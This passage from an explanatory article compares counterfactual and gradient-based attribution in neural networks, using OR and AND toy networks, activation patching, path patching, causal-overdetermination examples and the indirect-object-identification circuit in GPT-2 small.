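# Counterfactual and gradient-based attribution in neural networks: how the methods compare and what their answers depend on

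## What attribution asks, and two small networks for testing the methods

Attribution, in machine learning, means giving each part of a system a number for how much it contributed to something the system did. Here the system is a neural network, a function built from layers of simple arithmetic, with many adjustable numbers that training has fitted to examples. When a network labels a photograph "dog", or continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an attribution method can score each pixel, word or internal component. Researchers use these scores to see what a prediction depended on, find mislabelled training examples and choose which component of a model to edit.

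A *unit* here is any part that receives a score. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts units into three groups: features of the input, components inside the network, and examples in the training set. Each group has its own research community and vocabulary, but the techniques overlap heavily. Counterfactual and gradient methods exist for all three. A counterfactual method changes the unit, runs the network again (or, for a training example, retrains it) and records the difference. A gradient method estimates the effect of a change from the derivative of the output with respect to the unit.

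| Unit | Counterfactual method | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Input feature | Cover part of the image and rerun (occlusion) | Derivative of the output with respect to each pixel; integrated gradients |
| Internal component | Overwrite what the component computes and rerun (ablation, activation patching) | Attribution patching |
| Training example | Retrain without the example (leave-one-out) | Influence functions |

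Zhang and colleagues list a third technique, which fits a simple linear model to the results of many changes. They grant that this too can count as perturbing the system.

Much of the appeal of gradient methods is that they need little computation. Changing units one at a time takes at least one run of the network per unit, while one forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all units. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that some perturbation methods need hours for a single image.

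Gradient methods take less computation than counterfactual ones, but the methods' results differ, often by a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Some of this disagreement is approximation error, but a good deal of it arises because the methods measure different things that are described in the same words.

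An attribution score describes the network, not the world. If a network that grades loan applications relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, it does not follow that moving house would make anyone more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey list confusing claims about the network with claims about the world among the main sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

### The parts of a transformer

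Many of the units in later sections belong to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the initial state of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Every later layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back into it. This description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route by which layers affect one another.

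A layer has two blocks. The first contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors extracted from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. The second block is the *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron), which treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The nonlinear function is often the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the block's *neurons*, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are entries in the stream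 vector.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the whole computation adds up, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out:

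final stream = token vector + sum over all layers of (attention output + MLP output)

We can convert each term of the sum into its share of the logit for "Paris" and use the shares as attribution scores, but the terms depend on one another. Whatever a head in layer 3 adds to the stream becomes part of the input to every block after it, so removing the head also changes the later terms. How much the head contributed therefore depends on whether those later changes count, and on what replaces the head.

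### Four choices

The question "How much did this head contribute to the answer?" has no numerical answer until we specify what to measure. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) criticise questions such as "What does this head do?" for leaving the quantity to be measured implicit. Two papers can then use the same word for the results of different experiments. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the quantity and the kind of intervention before measuring anything.

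A formula in Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, puts most of what needs stating in view:

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the unit, z₁ is the value z takes when the network runs normally on x, and z₂ is the value the experimenter replaces it with. The *do* means that the experimenter sets the value directly, and m is a number read from the output. Mueller and colleagues call this replacement a counterfactual intervention. Joshi and colleagues call the same experiments "interventional" and reserve "counterfactual" for claims about what one particular prompt would have produced under an intervention that nobody ran.

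To use the formula, someone has to choose m, z and z₂. Whether to measure a finite difference at all is a fourth choice, which is easy to miss because the formula already contains the minus sign.

A language model outputs thousands of logits, and the **metric**, m, reduces them to one number. The probability of the right answer is the obvious candidate, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, prefer to score the logit because probabilities flatten out near 1. Their example is a network with a single logit equal to x₁ + x₂. When both inputs are 0, the probability is 0.5. Raising x₁ alone to 50 brings the probability almost to 1, so x₁ gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but the two inputs split the rise, so x₁'s score halves to 0.25 even though its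 contribution to the logit has doubled.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so if the metric is a single logit, a head that raised every logit equally would score high without affecting the prediction. The *logit difference*, the logit for one answer minus the logit for another, avoids this problem because the common shift cancels. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. But the score now depends on which second answer is chosen. Suppose the metric is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and some head supplies the information that a capital city belongs here. That head raises both logits by about the same amount and scores near zero, although the model might have said something quite different without it. The score is correct for the question "why Paris rather than Rome?" but misleading for a broader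 one.

**The units** are the pieces into which the analyst divides the system, and the choice of units affects the result. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Units inside a network can be whole layers, heads, neurons, or directions that combine many neurons. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that studying neurons one by one will not help if the network stores information in combinations of neurons rather than in single ones.

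**The baseline** is z₂, the value that counts as the unit's absence: zero, an average, or the unit's value on some other input.

**A finite change or a rate of change** is the choice that separates counterfactual methods from the simplest gradient methods. Ancona and colleagues explain it with money. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, so C comes to $115,000. The rates of change are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Measured as finite changes from a baseline of nothing invested, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, which reverses the ranking, since the first investment supplied nearly all of the capital. Both rankings are correct, because the rates of change measure the effect of adding another dollar, while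 the finite changes measure the effect of the dollars already invested.

Plain gradients measure how sensitive a network's output is to each input, even when someone wants to know how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested them on a regression problem in which three of the inputs had linear effects. The gradient was close to one for each of the three on every example, which matches the network's sensitivity to those inputs. The paper judges plain gradients unsuitable for measuring how much each input contributed.

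In the investment model, each input's contribution is its rate multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so 1.05 × 100,000 gives the $105,000. This works because the model is linear, so the rate is constant between the baseline and the actual value. Ancona and colleagues prove that four gradient-based methods, each of which multiplies some form of gradient by the input or by its distance from a baseline, agree exactly with one-at-a-time occlusion when the model is linear. We therefore can't use a linear model to tell these methods apart.

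The same four choices arise when the units are training examples. The metric might be the model's error on one test question. The unit is one example or a group of them, and the baseline is usually its absence from the training set. Measuring a finite change requires retraining without the example, while a rate of change describes how the trained model would respond to a very small reduction in the example's weight.

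### The OR network and the AND network

Two networks with two inputs each are small enough for a reader to check every later claim by hand, and neither is linear.

- The OR network computes y = min(1, a + b).
- The AND network computes y = ab.

In both networks, the actual values are a = b = 1 and the baseline is a = b = 0, so the output y goes from 0 to 1. The metric is y, and the units are a and b. Because the baseline, metric and units are fixed, any disagreement between two methods must come from how they measure attribution.

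| a | b | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ |

The first four rows are the ordinary logic gates. The last row is included because gradient methods also depend on what a network does between the baseline and the actual values, which is determined by the formulas and not by the logic.

The OR network needs just one ReLU, since min(1, a + b) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that behaves this way to illustrate saturation, where one input has already brought the output to its maximum and the other cannot raise it further. Something similar happens in a large model when two attention heads each copy the right name to the final position and either alone would have been enough. Two training documents that state the same fact can be redundant in the same way.

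Products like the one in the AND network occur in every attention head, because a head multiplies its attention weights by the vectors it has extracted. The head adds something useful only if it both attends to the right position and extracts the right content there. Shrikumar and colleagues use a different AND-like network, min(a, b), which matches ab in the first four rows of the table but gives ½ instead of ¼ in the last. They also trained a network on simulated DNA sequences 200 letters long. One of its tasks had the same AND-like structure, since it was to recognise sequences that contained both of two particular short patterns.

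Either a or b alone would have produced the 1 in the OR network, while the AND network needed both. The two inputs play identical roles in each formula, so it seems fair to give them equal scores, and since the output rose by exactly 1, half each is a natural guess. That guess gives both networks the same scores even though they respond very differently when one input is missing, so it is unclear whether half each correctly describes what caused the 1 in either network.

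## Ablation and activation patching: changing a part and measuring the result

The most direct way to find out what an input did in the OR or the AND network is to change that input and recompute the output. Inside a transformer, we change an *activation*, the number or vector that a unit has computed.

A common test case is *indirect object identification*, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should supply "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The metric is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.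 The task suits these experiments because changing one name changes the right answer while the rest of the sentence stays the same. Researchers still use it. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) runs it on six models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

### One experiment, step by step

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses two prompts that differ in one word. The *clean* prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and its answer is "Mary". The *corrupted* prompt replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", so its answer is "John". The metric in every run is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

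1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the chosen unit's activation with the stored clean one. The network computes everything after that unit afresh.
4. Compare the metric in the patched run with the metric in the other two.

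For the comparison, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use a normalised score:

score = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If the metric is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the unit scores 4.5/6, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch left the metric unchanged, and 1 means it restored the metric to its clean value. Scores can fall outside this range because a patch can move the metric past its clean value or in the wrong direction.

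Nanda patches the residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers, only the patch at the changed name matters. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final position without passing through any position in between. The prompts differ only at that name and the model produces its answer at the final position, so the effect had to start and end there. The experiment adds that the effect moves directly between the two, and shows in which layers it does so. As Nanda stresses, this tracks where the information about the second subject goes. It doesn't show what the network computes with that information. The model could detect the repeated name before or after the transfer, and the results would look much the same.

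### What to put in the unit's place

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of inputs. *Resampling ablation* sets it to its value on another input, chosen at random. In *activation patching*, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the advantage of patching over ablation with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations carry many facts about this prompt, including that it is in English, states a location, and names the Colosseum. Ablating a unit damages the model's output if the unit carries any of these facts. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language.

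However, patching can only find units whose activations differ between the two prompts. For example, suppose the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A head that represents only that the answer should be a country has the same activations in both runs, so it scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it.

Wang and colleagues removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps what those sentences share, such as the presence of a name at a given position, and discards the information about which name is repeated. They found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. The choice of replacement can change which heads look important.

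### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called *denoising*, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. It tests whether the unit's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

In the two test networks, the clean input is a = b = 1 and the corrupted input is a = b = 0. Patching either a or b alone gives these results.

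| Network | Noising: a becomes 0, b stays 1 | Effect | Denoising: a becomes 1, b stays 0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | output stays at 1 | 0 | output rises from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| AND | output falls from 1 to 0 | 1 | output stays at 0 | 0 |

Neither noising nor denoising gives a and b half each. Their scores add up to 0 or 2, although the output changed by 1. Averaging the two directions gives half each, but then the two networks look identical again.

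Heimersheim and Nanda note that noising finds both inputs of an AND, while denoising finds both inputs of an OR. Someone who only runs noising on a model with two redundant heads could therefore conclude that neither head matters. This is a real risk because noising is now the default way to measure importance in transformers, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026).

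Sufficiency also needs careful interpretation when one unit feeds another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that both words, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient, because restoring the head's output still leaves a random word where "Peace" should be. The neuron's clean value already reflects the effects of both words and the head. Denoising one late unit can thus restore the behaviour without identifying the earlier units that it normally depends on.

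In real models, how much noising and denoising results differ depends a good deal on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by each method. The rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

Published scores can be confusing too. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports denoising and noising on the same scale, where 1 means that the patched model behaves as it does on the clean prompt. A sufficient unit therefore has a high denoising score, but a necessary unit has a low noising score.

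### Path patching

Patching head A changes the input to every later block, so the result doesn't show whether A influences the answer only through head B, or directly while B reads A's output and boosts or dampens the signal. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which can distinguish these cases because it changes only what A sends to one chosen receiver.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a contrasting prompt, and store the activations from both.
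2. Run the original prompt again with A set to its contrasting value and every other head frozen at its original value. Record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and measure the metric.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through them. Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute, so they still count a route through an MLP block as direct. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the IOI task when the final logits were the receiver. Patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others raised it, so those two normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

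Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

G(x) = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network, so we can give each path its own copy:

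G = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

To test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output, we put the contrasting input into x₃ and leave the original input in the other three. If the output barely changes, that path is unimportant on those inputs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known explanation of how *induction heads* continue repeated text: a head in an earlier layer labels each token with the token before it, then the induction head looks for a label that matches the current token and copies the token it finds there. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. A revised set of paths, which let more of the first-layer heads pass on information, accounted for 48.6%. Patching whole heads could have confirmed that the induction heads matter without showing how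 much of their input the explanation left out.

### Why the metric matters

Changing the metric can change the findings even when the units and the baseline stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a unit that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, because probabilities near 0 or 1 change less for the same change in logit.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide units that hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda denoised the heads of GPT-2 small after replacing the second mention of the subject with the other name. The originally correct name then had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its score lay at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant a score below −0.027. One of the two heads that work against the right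 answer scored −0.022 and was not detected. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected. They still detected harmful heads with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

The choice of metric can change where in a sentence a model seems to recall a fact. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL at each token of the subject's name. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference, which is much weaker evidence that the last token has a special role in recalling the fact.

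But the logit difference can also be misleading. Suppose it is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that makes all tokens equally likely brings it to 0, which scores 0.5 even though the patch has restored nothing. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals this. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

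### The cost

Each patch needs its own forward pass. The number of passes grows in proportion to both the number of units and the number of prompts, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing each on 500 prompts takes 72,000 patched runs. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each separately at every position of a single 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Doing the same for its MLP neurons would take about 31 million.

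Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and splitting only the ones that matter. This saves a lot of computation but can miss small units whose effects cancel inside a larger one. Gradients can be used to estimate the effect of every unit from a few passes, but the estimates are somewhat less accurate than patching each unit.

### Where the method came from

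Activation patching grew out of *causal mediation analysis*, a statistical method for separating direct effects from indirect ones. A drug might act on a disease directly and also indirectly, by causing headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which itself affects the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the value it takes for "man". They found that relatively few units mediated much of the gender bias.

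Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising, which they called *causal tracing*, to look for stored facts. They corrupted prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

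By then different groups were using different corruptions and metrics. Zhang and Nanda compared these choices in 2023 and recommended replacing the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda published a practical guide that explained the asymmetry between noising and denoising.

Researchers now patch much larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies how Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters find rhymes. In one example, the first line ends in "bliss". Patching in an activation from the same line with "joy" as its last word made the model end the next line with "toy". Patching at the first line's last word had a clear effect only in models with 4 billion parameters or more, and patching at the line break had no detectable effect at any size.

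### What a large effect shows

A large patching effect shows that setting the activation to a particular value changes the metric by the measured amount on the prompts tested. This is a causal fact about the network and stronger evidence than a correlation between the activation and the output. If the prompts are well matched, the effect also shows that the activation carries information that differs between them and that later layers use.

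Patching can show that something at a position affects the output without showing what that something is. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which a language model does worse than chance on a task like indirect object identification (IOI). Patching the residual stream at the second mention of the subject raised the average score by 0.953, from below zero to 0.200. Patches at the first mention, the indirect object and a control position did not make the score positive. This locates the problem well, but the patch replaced everything the stream held at that position. The harmful information could have been that the name was repeated, which name it was, or a particular attention head's contribution.

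A large effect on one set of prompts also does not necessarily carry over to another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, because the same unit can serve different functions on different text. A small effect is weak evidence that a unit is uninvolved, as noising in the OR network shows.

A patch can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a geometric argument that this can happen when a patch replaces only some coordinates of an activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, its natural values all lie within distance 1 of the origin, and (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are two of those values. Copying the first coordinate of (0.9, 0) into (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the origin. A large effect from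 such a patch might reflect how the network handles a state it never otherwise enters.

Control experiments can rule out some of these explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching in unrelated states as a check and repeating the experiment on prompts not used to find the unit. One control in *Copying Before Suppression* replaces the original activation with a random vector of the same length. This disrupts the activation without adding information from another prompt, so if it had the same effect as the real patch, damage alone could explain the result.

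## When the effects of single parts do not add up

In the OR network, noising gives both inputs a score of zero, even though the output would have been 0 if both had been 0. Lawyers and philosophers encountered this problem long before researchers began patching neural networks. Noising a unit is a version of the *but-for test*, which courts use to decide whether one event caused another. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test works for most everyday causes, but it fails when a second cause would have produced the same effect on its own.

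### Overdetermination and preemption

*Overdetermination* occurs when several causes act together and each would have been enough on its own. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match would burn down the whole forest. The forest would still have burned if only one arsonist had dropped a match, so neither match caused the fire by the but-for test. The paper compares this with a damper forest, where a single match would die out. The fire there needs both matches, so both pass the test. The dry forest behaves like the OR network and the damper one like the AND network.

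In *preemption*, one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In a standard example, used by Halpern (2015) in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. Unlike the arsonists, Suzy and Billy deserve different verdicts.

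Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that overdetermination and preemption affect any method that changes one component of a network at a time. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms, another to political terms, and both feed a third neuron that predicts country names. On a question that contains both kinds of term, either neuron alone may bring the third close to its maximum. Ablating only one then changes very little, so an analyst who tests neurons one at a time would discard both. Preemption is easier to uncover, because the analyst can ablate a component already known to matter and see whether others then start to matter.

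Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, and removing any one of them has a measurable effect. But Mueller argues that missing even a few components could matter, because the misses would not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablating one component at a time would systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

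### Testing a cause while something else stays fixed

To rescue the but-for test, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that causes can act through chains, so that A is a cause of C if C depends on B and B depends on A. Mueller explains why this is risky. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depended on the ducking and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, one neuron can strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow in a diagram of a network as a local claim about the two units it connects.

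Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but allow us to suppose that other things were different when we apply it. To test the first arsonist's match, we suppose that the second arsonist dropped no match. The forest then burns if the first match is dropped and survives if it isn't, so the first match counts as a cause, and so does the second by the same argument. In the forest that needs both matches to burn, both count as causes without our supposing anything different about the other match.

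In the test networks, this means patching in both directions. Denoising tests a with b at 0, and noising tests a with b at 1. If an effect in either direction is enough, both inputs count as causes in both networks. Mueller similarly advises ablating a component where it is active, injecting a high activation where it is inactive, and keeping the component if either makes a difference.

But if we could suppose anything, Billy's throw would also be a cause, since it makes a difference if Suzy never throws. Halpern and Pearl add a condition that, roughly speaking, excludes suppositions that interfere with the process that produced the effect. Under Halpern's later, simpler definition, we may freeze other factors while testing one, but only at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw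 is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever factors we freeze, the bottle still shatters without it.

We can run the same experiment inside a network. We remove a head and hold the later components at their outputs from the ordinary run, so that none of them can make up for the loss.

Halpern's definition also distinguishes the test networks. In the AND network, each input is a cause. In the OR network, freezing b at its actual value of 1 leaves a with no effect, so neither input is a cause by itself, only part of a cause made up of both. However, this result depends on which variables we include. In a version of the OR case with lightning and a dropped match, Halpern adds variables that record whether the fire started from the match alone, from the lightning alone or from both. We can then freeze "match alone" and "lightning alone" at their actual value of "no", and the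 lightning and the match each become a full cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as a feature, because people who argue about causes are often arguing about how to describe what happened. For attribution, this means the choice of units can change the answer.

Philosophers still disagree about how to define what caused a particular event. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls these definitions by far the most influential, but it also refers to dozens of papers that try to improve on them. The definitions also give only a yes or a no, whereas attribution needs a number.

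### The interaction term

Vaidvanathan and colleagues quantify the gap between noising and denoising. In their notation, a is the whole clean prompt (not the first input of the test networks here), a′ is the corrupted prompt, M is the unit, and Y is the metric. Y(a, M(a′)) is the metric on a clean run with the unit set to its corrupted value, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the metric on a corrupted run with the unit set to its clean value.

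denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = PIE

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = PIE + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

PIE stands for *pure indirect effect*, the unit's effect when everything that bypasses it stays corrupted. INT is the *interaction*, how much the unit's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from corrupted to clean. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the third.

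For the test networks, let the unit be the first input. The second input is then everything that bypasses it.

| Network | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | PIE | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The unit affects the output only when the other input is absent in the OR network, and only when it is present in the AND network. The total change in the output is the PIE, plus the effect of the bypass with the unit corrupted, plus INT, which is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for OR and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for AND.

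The names can be confusing because their meanings vary between papers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow one convention in statistics and call the noising effect the *natural indirect effect*. Judea Pearl originally used that name for the quantity that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the PIE.

### Why transformers interact

In a transformer, the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers past each attention head. The heads in a layer add their outputs to the stream, and later layers receive the sum. Patching one head changes only one term of this sum. The effect of that change depends on the other terms because the later layers are nonlinear. Attention multiplies activations together, neurons switch on and off, and normalisation divides the stream by its size.

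For smooth networks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for how large the interaction is:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the unit's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the unit, and H̄ is an average of the metric's second derivatives, which measure how sharply the later computation curves. In the AND network, both changes are 1 and the mixed second derivative of ab is 1, so INT is 1. The OR network has a sharp bend instead of a smooth curve, so the formula doesn't apply there, but we can still compute INT from the four runs.

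INT is zero if either the unit or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if their effects on the metric add, as they do when the later layers are linear over the relevant range. Otherwise, INT tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, noising and denoising rank the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. Prompt similarity also helps explain why the correlation on the indirect object identification (IOI) task falls from 0.919 to 0.509 when three unrelated names replace the swapped ones.

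Some popular benchmarks contain almost no interaction. Researchers often test their methods on small transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from short programs, because the correct explanation is then known in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs, and in 99 of them INT was practically zero for every unit and every pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so patching one variable seldom changes the effect of another. A method that does well on these programs may still work poorly on a trained language model.

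### The IOI circuit

A *circuit* is a small subgraph of a network's units and connections to which researchers attribute a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI task in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching and sorted the heads into seven groups. The roles below refer to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

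| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first mention |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back at the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", look at the token after the first one and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" (the subject, S) |
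| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names by computing what each one would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

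Because this circuit is unusually well understood, it is a good place to see how interaction affects the scores. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised and denoised every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The table shows some results in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | Noising effect |
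|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads, but interaction cancels nearly all of it, and the head ranks only twelfth by noising. L9H6 has the second-largest PIE but a negative noising effect, so the model does better on average when this head is corrupted. Noising alone would therefore suggest that L9H6 is harmful, even though it copies the right name.

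### Removing several heads at once

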